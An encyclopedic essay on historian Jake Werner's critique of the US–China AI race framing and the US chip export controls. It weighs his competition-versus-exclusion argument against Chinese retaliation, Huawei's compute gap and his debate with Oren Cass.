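# Jake Werner's critique of the US–China AI race and of zero-sum technology policy

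## Who Jake Werner is and what he has written about China, technology and AI

Jake Werner is a historian of modern China who directs the East Asia program at the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, a Washington think tank that favours diplomacy and military restraint. He argues that the United States claims to be competing with China while trying to shut it out of the most valuable parts of the world economy, and that this exclusion leads toward conflict. The argument bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because many American officials and company heads describe AI as a race against China that the United States must win. Werner also attacks their main tool for slowing China down, the US export restrictions on advanced semiconductors and the machines that make them (the chip controls, in force since October 2022). He has written very little about AI itself.

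### What winning would mean

The race framing is the view that the United States and China are in a contest over AI that one of them must win. Its supporters disagree about the prize. Kulacki (2025), a critic, summarizes the boldest version in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*. In this version, the two countries are racing to build a superintelligence, the winner will dominate the world, and winning justifies any sacrifice. Klaassen and McDonald, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, describe a contest over who can train the most powerful language model and come closest to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Drexel (2026) supports the race framing in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*. He thinks Washington is right to worry about military and economic advantage,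 and that the values the technology will carry are also at stake. According to the Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like.

In this debate, a situation is zero-sum when one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. A contest is winner-take-all when whoever comes first gains and keeps nearly all the benefit. Two shops that divide a fixed number of customers are in a zero-sum contest, but each may keep half the trade for decades. A race for a drug patent is close to winner-take-all for the companies, but it is not zero-sum, because patients gain whichever company wins. AI is only partly zero-sum. Military advantage is nearly so, because it means being stronger than someone else, but a medicine that an American AI system discovers can also treat people in Shanghai.

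Werner uses the terms "winner-take-all" and "zero-sum" to describe the world economy. In *A Program for Progressive China Policy*, his July 2024 brief for the Quincy Institute, "winner-take-all" describes how investors seeking quick returns put money into rich neighbourhoods, cities and countries and leave everyone else behind. "Zero-sum" describes the struggle that follows when there is too little growth for both the United States and China to prosper. He thinks governments could change this by reforming the world economy, and his argument does not depend on the properties of any one technology.

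The case that AI is winner-take-all depends on three beliefs. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the idea in the online AI policy publication Transformer, they became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The first, "short timelines", was that AGI was imminent. The second, "fast takeoff", was that it would arrive suddenly. The usual reasoning is that an AI able to do AI research would help to build a better one, so a lead of a few months would widen. The third, "decisive strategic advantage", was that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. If AGI is decades off, the country behind has time to catch up. If progress is gradual, that country gets nearly the same technology a little later. If being first brings large profits but no lasting power over others, the contest looks like many earlier ones in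 technology.

The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the conclusion on commercial grounds. It argues that AI models are fast becoming commodities, since the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. That is good evidence that leads in the market for AI products do not last, but weaker evidence against the belief in a fast takeoff, which concerns what happens once AI systems do much of the research themselves.

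### How the idea took hold in Washington

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used these fears to argue against restrictions. In 2018, as Transformer recounts, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors used similar arguments to call for military spending, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

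Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is the most important figure in Werner's account. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed its chip controls the following year. On 17 May 2023 Schmidt told the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the United States and its allies "must maintain our technological lead over China", and said that free societies, open markets and democratic government were at stake. Werner quotes this testimony in *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations*, a Quincy Institute brief from September 2023, as one example of a habit he finds across Washington of treating China as the embodiment of everything that threatens America's future.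 The sentences he quotes are about technology in general. The brief also quotes Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, who had said a month before Schmidt testified, and six months after the chip controls were imposed, that the United States did not seek winner-take-all competition with China.

By the end of Biden's term, his administration had organised its AI policy around the race with China. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with the president's senior staff "came back to China". Outside government, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly while restricting rivals' access to chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that year that the survival of the free world depended on the outcome of the race.

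The Trump administration continued the AI race but changed what winning meant. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opens by stating that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI. Colin Kahl's essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which QOSHE carried as *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), describes the plan's premise as a contest with one finish line and one victor, who gains overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. Yet several of the officials responsible did not expect AGI soon. For David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". That goal concerns market share and is a reason to sell chips to China, whereas the fear that China will reach AGI first is a reason to withhold them. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than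 for China to have an incentive to make its own.

Some hawks thought the plan hardly dealt with China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complained that it mentions the country only twice, neither time with concern for Beijing's political aims. In its comments to the administration on the plan, OpenAI had mentioned China more than thirty times, Transformer found, and invoked it for every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The race with China also came up in state politics. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests of powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". A political fund that the firm launched in August 2025 with OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would, in its words, "enable China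 to gain global AI superiority".

Most of this history comes from one article that argues for a position. Its author is writing a paper on the subject with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race toward decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer, which published the article, discloses that its main funder also paid for two of the research centres that appear to have shaped Biden's policy. The lobbying is still well documented. It shows who benefits from the race framing, but a company can benefit from a warning that is true. Transformer acknowledges that some of the people who spread this warning believe it.

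### Werner's career

Werner's background is in history and political economy. According to the Quincy Institute, he earned a doctorate in history at the University of Chicago, held research fellowships in Shanghai and Taiwan, and worked at Boston University's Global Development Policy Center before joining the institute. His biography mentions no technical work on AI.

The institute, founded in 2019, holds that efforts to maintain American dominance by coercive force are "neither possible nor desirable", and it wants vigorous diplomacy in place of what it calls endless war. Werner also cofounded Justice Is Global, which campaigns for reforms to the world economy and which Truthout's *Jake Werner* describes as a project of the organising network People's Action. Justice Is Global co-published his 2024 brief, which he addressed to American progressives, though Quincy noted that it was also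 trying to build a conservative case for the same policy. Werner is an advocate, and his policy papers are part of a campaign against confrontation with China that he joined in The Nation in August 2019, three years before the chip controls.

### His writings on China and technology

The Nation's *Jake Werner* page and the Quincy Institute's own publications give the following sequence from 2022 onward.

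- 18 October 2022, *The Nation*: Werner argues that China and Russia pose different problems for the United States, and that reform of the global system depends on understanding the difference.
- 21 November 2022, *The Nation*: he blames the collapse of US–China relations on zero-sum thinking among the elites of both countries.
- 9 February 2023, *The Nation*, with William D. Hartung: the two call for "constructive coexistence" and maintain that war with China is preventable.
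- 22 March 2023, *The Nation*: he urges Biden to stop pushing Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin closer together.
- September 2023, Quincy Brief 45, *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations*: he separates competing with China from excluding it, and argues that exclusion is what leads to conflict.
- September 2023, Quincy Brief 46, the Quincy Institute's *Common Good Diplomacy*: he proposes to steady the relationship through joint reforms of the international order, in which he thinks both countries have a stake.
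- 1 November 2023, *The Nation*: he holds up California governor Gavin Newsom's visit to China as a model of intelligent dialogue.
- 5 June 2024, *The Nation*: he argues that demonising China lets Republicans unite around an authoritarian agenda at home.
- 30 July 2024, Quincy Brief 62, *A Program for Progressive China Policy*: he warns progressives that conflict with China would foreclose most of what they want.
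- 12 September 2024, *The Nation*: he advises Democrats against trying to outflank Republicans on China.
- 2 April 2025, *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper: in an interview he calls for the United States and China to work together on the problems that AI may cause.
- 3 April 2025, *The Nation*: he warns that Trump's attack on the global order endangers a deal that Beijing might otherwise accept.
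- December 2025, Quincy Policy Note 20: he is one of seven contributors to Beebe, Hartung and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 NSS and Restraint*, a set of reactions to Trump's National Security Strategy.
- 11 May 2026, Quincy Policy Note 26, *An Opening for a New US–China Economic Relationship*: he proposes to admit Chinese investment in advanced industries on conditions such as technology transfer and good jobs.
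- 26 May 2026, *The Nation*: after the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, he argues that hawkish rhetoric does not grapple with the complex challenges of China's rise.

Werner probably also wrote a November 2023 essay in *Time*. It makes the same argument as Brief 45, in places word for word. Both texts describe high technology as the Chinese economy's "escape route from the danger of financial collapse". Werner's biography lists *Time* among his outlets, and the Quincy Institute announced the essay on its website in *Xi and Biden Must Overcome the Hawks* (2023). But the announcement doesn't name an author, so the attribution rests on the resemblance between the two texts.

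One item in that list, the *China Daily* interview, is about AI. Its published text (Dang, 2025, *Quincy researcher*) is a few short paragraphs that introduce a video. None of his titles in *The Nation* concerns AI. Neither do the recent headlines on the *Jake Werner* page of Responsible Statecraft, Quincy's online magazine, although the summary of a piece on TikTok refers to "an emerging tech war". He has also written for *Foreign Affairs* and *The Guardian*, and may have written about AI there, but no essay of his devoted to it has been found. "The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable", which *Palladium* published in August 2024, is easily mistaken for his work but is by Grace Werner.

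The policy papers also barely mention AI. The main text of Brief 45 uses the words "artificial intelligence" only in a clause identifying Eric Schmidt. Policy Note 26, written when the AI race was a regular topic of debate in Washington, discusses batteries, electric cars and robotics but does not mention AI. Werner's connection to the subject is his criticism of the chip controls, which he calls a blockade. He objects to them because both American and Chinese leaders see advanced semiconductors as a foundation of future economic growth. The same chips train and run AI models, so his objection applies to AI policy whether or not he had AI in mind. But the officials who tightened the controls after ChatGPT did so partly because they feared a decisive strategic advantage, and Werner does not address that fear in either paper.

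## Competition and exclusion: the argument against shutting China out of advanced technology

Werner's objection to the chip controls rests on a distinction between competing with a rival and excluding it. In the Quincy Institute's Brief 45, he complains that Washington calls both "competition", a word that can cover anything from a chess game to a world war. Officials can therefore use it for any measure against China and accuse Beijing of refusing to compete when it retaliates.

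### Coke and Pepsi, Sinaloa and Jalisco

Competition, in Werner's sense, is a contest between two sides in a shared space, such as a sport, a ranking or the market for a product. Healthy competition keeps the two sides connected and lets the loser compete again. Exclusion is an attempt to restrict a rival so that it can no longer compete in a space it used to share. A drinks company competes with a rival when it cuts prices to win over the rival's customers, but it excludes the rival if it gets every bottle maker in the country to stop supplying it.

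Werner accepts that exclusion can work when the other side is far weaker or no longer cares about the field. But he writes that shutting out a strong rival that wants to stay in it "necessarily leads to conflict if the domain is significant".

Werner contrasts Coke and Pepsi with two Mexican drug cartels, Sinaloa and Jalisco, to explain why some rivalries stay peaceful. He argues that the common explanation, that the companies respect norms and the cartels flout them, only restates the problem because it doesn't explain why anyone respects norms. In his account, peaceful rivals need an outside framework of rules that limits what they may do to each other. The framework must also embody a common good beyond their separate interests, which gives both a reason to keep the rules. He thinks Washington attends to the rules and neglects the common good, which he considers more important. Without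 a common good, each side expects the other to cheat and is tempted to strike first, usually believing that it is defending itself.

Coke and Pepsi keep the rules partly because courts can punish them, but no court can punish the United States or China, so the comparison is imperfect. Werner acknowledges that nothing stands above the two countries, which means they would have to keep the rules almost entirely for the sake of the common good. He offers two precedents. From 1971 until the end of the Cold War, Washington and Beijing shared the aim of containing the Soviet Union. From the early 1980s they also shared a commitment to market-led globalization, which weakened after the 2008 financial crisis. These precedents show that countries with opposed political systems can share a project, but the first needed a common enemy, and the second broke down, by Werner's own account, once Chinese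 firms began to challenge American ones directly. He wants to build a successor through what he calls common good diplomacy, joint projects that serve both countries and others.

### The argument in four premises

Werner does not number his steps, but the argument comes down to four premises.

1. Both countries regard advanced technology as vital to their prosperity and power.
2. A strong country that wants to stay in a vital field will not accept removal from it.
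3. Every restriction leaves gaps, and closing them takes further restrictions.
4. Retaliation convinces each side that the other is hostile, which builds support for still more restrictions.

Werner therefore thinks Washington cannot exclude China from a few chosen sectors and keep the rest of the relationship calm. He compares the process to an empire that expands to secure its frontier and then has a new frontier to secure.

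Werner rejected Xi Jinping's claim that the United States was pursuing "comprehensive containment", and accepted that the Biden administration's measures were targeted. He argued that they left Chinese companies free to sell cheap goods but shut them out of the most profitable sectors and the richest markets, with the aim of trapping China "in a position of permanent subordination". Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, gave this argument some support in 2021 when she said that the United States needed to work with Europe "if we really want to slow down China's rate of innovation".

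### The chip controls as the main example

Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) describe the US export controls of October 2022 as an "economic bomb". The controls covered American-made chip equipment anywhere in the world and barred Americans from helping Chinese companies develop the technology. Officials said the aim was to deny China the chips behind its military modernization and surveillance. Bradford, Li and Waxman add that these chips also support China's broader economy. Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the essential machinery, later joined the controls.

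Werner argues that the 2022 controls "freeze" China's capacity because they do not loosen as the technology advances. A different rule could let China buy technology that was, for example, two generations old, so that its companies kept improving while staying a fixed distance behind. Alan Estevez, an official who drew up the controls, said that China was welcome to make the simple chips used in airbags but could not have the most advanced ones. Under a fixed limit of that kind, the permitted chips fall further behind the best ones every year.

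"Freeze" is a fair description of the 2022 policy, but so far China has kept advancing, though with a long lag. Somala and Bye (2026) compared Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, with its American competitor in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They expect Huawei to improve its chips substantially but still be about four years behind in 2030, roughly the same gap as now. Washington also relaxed the limit in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that it had previously kept from China.

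Werner argues that a lag in chips threatens the Chinese Communist Party because its right to rule rests on the claims that it ended a century of domination by foreign powers and that it brought development and opportunity to the people. When several of those same powers band together to hold back Chinese industry, they challenge both claims. Werner says the controls also threaten the economy's "escape route". Since the global financial crisis, Chinese growth, government revenue and family savings have all depended on a huge property bubble. To deflate it without a crash, the leadership needs another source of growth, and after a decade of searching it has settled on high technology.

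This is the weakest part of his case. He supports it with a March 2023 speech in which Xi spoke of challenges "of unprecedented severity" to the country's development. The speech is good evidence of alarm, but it doesn't show that chips were the cause. In May 2026, Werner himself wrote in Policy Note 26 that Chinese businesses were taking the lead in a growing number of frontier industries, including batteries and robotics. If so, much of the escape route stayed open despite the controls. That fits his claim that the United States cannot shut China out, but it weakens his claim that trying to do so endangers the Chinese economy.

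The premise about gaps has held up much better. After the 2022 controls, a Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country, such as Malaysia. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule intended to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need one too. Bills before Congress would also track chips after sale and compel allies to match American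 restrictions on Chinese chipmakers (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). A policy that began with sales to China now regulates data centres in Brazil, though defenders can fairly answer that every law needs its loopholes closed.

### Chinese retaliation since 2023

When Werner wrote Brief 45, China had done little in response to the US controls. It had restricted exports of two niche metals used in semiconductors, partly banned the American chipmaker Micron, and withheld approval for a merger between Intel and the chipmaker Tower. Many in Washington concluded that the controls could safely continue, but Werner predicted that China's response would become "more and more combative and increasingly exclusionary in its own right".

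In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China cut off exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have civilian and military uses. In April 2025 it began to require licences to export seven rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that two of them, dysprosium and terbium, are critical for the magnets in electric vehicles and missiles, and that China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. In October 2025 Beijing added five more elements and, for the first time, claimed control over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, a method the United States had long used with semiconductors.

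Tariffs complicate the test, because China's steps in 2025 came during a tariff fight with the Trump administration and would probably have been milder without it. Still, the chips were part of the bargaining. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart Chinese shipments of key materials.

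The escalation paused in the autumn of 2025, when Trump and Xi met in South Korea and China suspended its October rules for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension by two months. The April licences remain in force. The truce also held despite new restrictions from both sides. In August 2026, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026), Beijing tightened export controls on drones and their components in response to American restrictions. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) records that after the November rule on data centres, the Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of "typical economic coercion", nearly the same phrase Raimondo had used about China's ban on Micron in 2023. A week later, though,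 Beijing extended its suspension of the curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, as The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) reports.

After meeting Xi, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and Washington cleared ten companies. A senior official pressed staff to speed up the licences, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. This time Beijing delayed the sales. It let the first chips in only in August 2026, case by case, and required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of that generation to China in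 a single quarter before it stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) attributes Beijing's limits to its wish to depend less on American technology.

Werner was right that Chinese retaliation would grow harsher and more exclusionary. His idea of a spiral fits the record less well, because both governments became more careful once China could do serious harm. When Trump was asked why Lutnick's department had been slow to restrict sales of chips to a company suspected of diverting them to China, he suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. That looks like deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other can hurt it, and it has produced some calm but no common good. Werner could reply that a truce renewed two months at a time is not very stable, and that he warned in 2023 against reading too much into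 a thaw. Another year or two of evidence would help settle this.

### The case for the controls

Defenders of the controls say that China wanted to be self-reliant long before the United States restricted anything. Beijing published Made in China 2025, its plan to lead in strategic industries, in May 2015, more than seven years before the chip controls. If China always meant to replace its foreign suppliers, it was already withdrawing from the shared market, and selling it chips would only help it through the transition. This challenges the argument that exclusion provokes China because China wants to take part. Werner replies in a footnote that Chinese leaders modelled the plan on similar German and American programmes and were surprised by the backlash. The Atlantic Council partly supports both sides, reporting that Xi has pushed for self-sufficiency in technology and that the push has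 intensified since the controls. Beijing's coolness toward the H200 seems to favour the defenders. But by 2026 Chinese planners had watched Washington tighten and loosen the rules for more than three years. They would have been foolish to rely on a supplier that might stop again, and nobody can say what they would have done without the controls.

The military argument is harder for Werner to answer, because it doesn't dispute any of the four premises. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke of a "high fence around a small yard", which meant cutting off only advanced technology with military relevance, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of export controls since the Cold War. Oren Cass, chief economist at the conservative think tank American Compass, told a House committee in January 2026 that a country's total computing power was becoming a key determinant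 of its military and economic capabilities. Someone who believes this can grant that China will resist, that the controls will spread and that relations will suffer, and still prefer all of that to a better-armed China. The premise that the technology is vital even helps defenders of the controls, since it makes denying it to China more valuable. *Back & Forth 5*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that most critics of the controls underplay threats to national security. Werner does so in Brief 45, where he notes that officials call the controls carefully tailored but replies only that both governments see the technology as the basis of future growth. The same chip can be a basis of growth and a justified target of military controls, and he never weighs the danger of a hostile China against the danger of a stronger one.

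Defenders of exclusion can also cite the Cold War, when the United States and its partners denied advanced military technology to the Soviet bloc for decades without a war between the superpowers. Werner could reply that the Soviet Union had never been part of the Western market and so had no place in it to lose, and that a second cold war is the outcome he is trying to prevent.

Finally, the controls appear to be at least slowing China down. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 6 million, and that its flagship chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Huawei's total output would therefore provide roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia's. Huawei depends on a manufacturer that cannot buy the machines needed to make the densest chips, and China is unlikely to have its own machines before 2030.

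*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, and used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site's capacity was equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022 (90 per cent range: 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Comparing single sites exaggerates the difference between the countries, because China can spread its chips over many places. Cass put the American advantage in total computing power at five to one.

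The shortage of AI chips has affected Chinese companies. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI labs, in training a model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in a single year would give it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

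These figures count against Werner's statement that the United States "will not be able to exclude China". They do not disprove the premise that China will refuse to accept exclusion, since a country can resent a shortage for years without being able to end it. Epoch AI also expects part of the shortage to ease, with Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, an essential component of AI chips, shrinking from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Some defenders of the controls say openly that their aim is to gain time. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* (2024) proposes using controls to slow Chinese innovation while the United States rebuilds its industry and its alliances. Werner would call this exclusion, and its supporters might well agree. How useful that time is depends largely on whether the belief in a fast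 takeoff is right. Brief 45 treats the controls as a fight over economic growth, whereas CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* holds that they are about advanced AI and the computing power it needs.

### Chinese investment and the exchange with Oren Cass

By 2026 Werner had shifted his focus from how exclusion harms peace to how it harms American business. Policy Note 26 describes three harms to American firms. They lose customers in the world's second-largest economy, and with them revenue that would have paid for research. Tariffs reduce the pressure on them to improve. They also lose contact with Chinese engineers and suppliers, from whom they could learn in fields where China now leads. For support, Werner relies mainly on Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, who found test-driving cars in China "humbling".

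The harm from exclusion is easier to see for cars than for AI chips. Cass told the House committee that Nvidia was sold out and its customers faced long waits, so a chip sold to China was one that an American company could not have. He added that chip companies were already among the most profitable in the world and had no trouble raising money for research. American companies may still have something to learn from Chinese engineers, because Chinese labs publish strong models, but Werner doesn't make that argument.

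Werner proposes inviting Chinese companies to build factories in the United States under conditions. He points to a European Commission proposal under which Chinese investments above €100 million would have to meet four of six requirements, including joint ventures, technology transfer, local jobs and local production. China imposed similar terms on Western companies during its own rise. Werner also cites the 1980s, when many Americans feared that Japanese corporations would wipe out American manufacturing. The US government combined selective protection with encouragement to build locally, and Japanese firms now account for nearly a third of car manufacturing in the United States. Werner concedes that these firms lowered labour standards, and he wants stronger standards this time. He urges the United States to act soon, because China still needs access to the American market and will have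 less reason to accept conditions as it advances.

Cass had attacked the idea in a letter to Trump, which American Compass (2026) published in March. Chinese firms, he wrote, would steal American technology and use state subsidies to undercut their competitors. Once they had taken over the market, they could move production back to China and leave American industry hollowed out. He also raised a diplomatic objection. Washington had been pressing its trading partners to refuse Chinese investment, and they would be unlikely to keep refusing if the United States began to accept it.

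Werner calls the fear of a Chinese takeover "catastrophizing" and attributes it to a "crisis of confidence in American vitality", which explains his opponents' fear more than it answers it. His conditions partly address the fear, since a company that must form joint ventures and use local suppliers would find it harder to leave, and one that must hand over technology has less opportunity to take it. But the conditions need a government able to enforce them for years, and Werner himself lists close monitoring of both American and Chinese companies among the "crucial questions". Japan was also an American ally, so depending on its factories was far less worrying than depending on China's. He doesn't answer the point about trading partners, except to observe that Europe, Canada, Japan and South Korea are already letting Chinese companies in.

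## Securitized thinking: what China wants from AI and how far it has come

The case for shutting China out of advanced technology depends partly on what China would do with that technology. Cass expects Chinese companies to hollow out American industry, and defenders of the chip controls expect Beijing to use better chips to strengthen its military. Werner thinks people in Washington reach such conclusions too easily because of securitized thinking, the habit of seeing more and more of a rival's actions as threats to national security.

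### How Werner thinks Washington misreads China

In the Quincy Institute's Brief 45, Werner traces securitized thinking to the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when elites in both countries began to worry about their own legitimacy. His most telling example is a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on how China pressures Japan without using force. Besides military movements near disputed islands, the study lists purchases of forest land in Hokkaido and small protests by Chinese citizens living in Japan. Werner objects that the study gives no evidence of government involvement in either, so including them makes sense only if any Chinese person might be working for Beijing.

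Evidence does little to correct this way of thinking, because someone who is sure that China wants to dominate will believe its threats and treat its offers as tricks. Werner cites a bipartisan Senate bill to cut off Chinese development finance from the Inter-American Development Bank, even though Latin America was short of investment. One sponsor said Beijing was using the bank to extend its "nefarious influence".

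Werner's broader complaint is that Washington sees China "as a monolith with Xi Jinping pulling the levers". He describes a fragmented society whose leaders pursue several aims at once:

- economic growth and more advanced industry
- the legitimacy of the Communist Party
- higher international status
- fewer vulnerabilities
- a "hazily defined" mission of national revival

The United States could accept most of these aims. China can grow richer without making Americans poorer, and a government that worries about its legitimacy has good reason to avoid a ruinous war. The aim of reducing vulnerabilities is harder to accept, because American forces in Japan and the Philippines make China feel vulnerable, and anything that weakens those forces makes the two countries feel less safe.

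The companion paper, the Quincy Institute's Brief 46, goes further and calls both countries status quo powers, meaning that each wants to reform the international order without overthrowing it. Werner's main reason is that China grew rich through open trade and still depends on it. He adds that China has not fought a war since 1979. He also lists behaviour that fits the label badly, including economic coercion of South Korea, Australia and Lithuania and militarized conduct around Taiwan and in the South China Sea. He advises judging each Chinese initiative by whether it eases or worsens zero-sum pressures. That is sensible, but his main reason supports the status quo label only in part. China's past gains from the existing order explain why it would keep the parts that still benefit it, such as open export markets, but not why a much stronger China would accept American military dominance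 in Asia.

Werner finds securitized thinking in Beijing too. Brief 45 describes a leadership that in some ways places security above development and is building its ability to resist American pressure and, if necessary, to fight and win a war. He condemns the forced assimilation of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, the suppression of Hong Kong's democracy movement and increasingly intrusive surveillance. Werner (2026), in *An Alternative View of What's Next After the Trump-Xi Summit*, contrasts these "highly coercive domestic policies" with a foreign policy that he calls generally cautious and restrained. His fair account of Beijing creates a difficulty for his argument, because if Chinese leaders also see threats everywhere, they may use AI for military and police purposes even if they began by wanting growth.

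His picture of Washington now fits Congress better than it fits the White House. In the same essay he describes a resolution, sponsored by 16 leading senators of both parties, that calls China America's "foremost rival". But the Trump administration's 2026 National Defense Strategy says a "decent peace" acceptable to both countries is possible. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, complain that the strategy makes this claim "quite without substance".

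### The case that China wants to displace the United States

Rush Doshi's *The long game* (2021) makes the most detailed argument for the view that Werner rejects. Doshi, who later worked on China policy at Biden's National Security Council, argues that since the end of the Cold War China has followed a grand strategy to displace the United States, first in Asia and then in the world. In his account, China first blunted American power in its own region, then began building a regional order of its own after the 2008 financial crisis, and since about 2016 has been trying to do both worldwide. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The China Reckoning, With Rush Doshi*, he said the contest was fundamentally about "order", meaning the mixture of coercion, consent and legitimacy that lets one country get its way over others. He sees China's desire to lead in AI and other technologies as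 part of this strategy.

Werner mentions Doshi's book in a footnote to Brief 45, saying it surveys the tensions between the two countries "ably though one-sidedly". In the main text he puts "displace" in quotation marks and argues that such accounts are too rigid for a messy reality. He doesn't go through Doshi's evidence, much of which comes from Communist Party documents.

Others have challenged that kind of evidence more directly. Brookings' *Does the United States need a China rethink?* discusses Melanie Sisson's warning that American scholars often quote Chinese leaders out of context to support what they already believe. Sisson concludes that China wants to restore its standing as a leading power, a more modest aim than global primacy. In September 2025 Werner hosted a discussion with David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan about their article, which also reached less alarming conclusions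 than most. The Quincy Institute's event announcement, *What Does China Want?*, acknowledges that some China specialists had accused the article of serious misinterpretation and blind spots. Both camps rely heavily on official statements, and China's government publishes so many that either camp can find quotations to support its view.

China's actions are better evidence, but mixed. Dodge and Hochberg say American and Chinese goals are "fundamentally at odds" and point to Chinese planning for an invasion of Taiwan. A country can support open trade and still be ready to take Taiwan by force, so the label "status quo power" is too broad to settle the matter. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Will China Dominate the Future?* takes a middle position, arguing that China wants to displace the United States as a global power more than to replace it, and cares more about winning respect for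 its own political system than about exporting Marxism-Leninism.

This middle position seems the most plausible, and on this view Werner and Doshi disagree less about motives than they appear to. A Party that wanted only security and prestige might still try to push American forces out of its neighbourhood. The two men differ mainly over whether the United States could satisfy China with less. Werner thinks Chinese aims can still change and that American hostility is hardening them. If Doshi is right that the strategy dates from the end of the Cold War, it began long before the chip controls, and lifting those controls would probably not change it much.

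### What Beijing wants from AI

Werner has hardly applied his account to AI, but it suggests that the Chinese government would care most about growth and reducing its dependence on foreigners, and much less about being first to AGI.

Much of China's AI policy fits this account. The State Council's AI Plus policy, issued in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science, consumer goods and public services, with adoption of AI agents and smart devices passing 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) contrasts American AI, driven by private investment, with a Chinese effort that follows state planning and places great weight on self-reliance in chips. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, argues in an essay carried by QOSHE that the two countries are "not converging on the same path to AI leadership".

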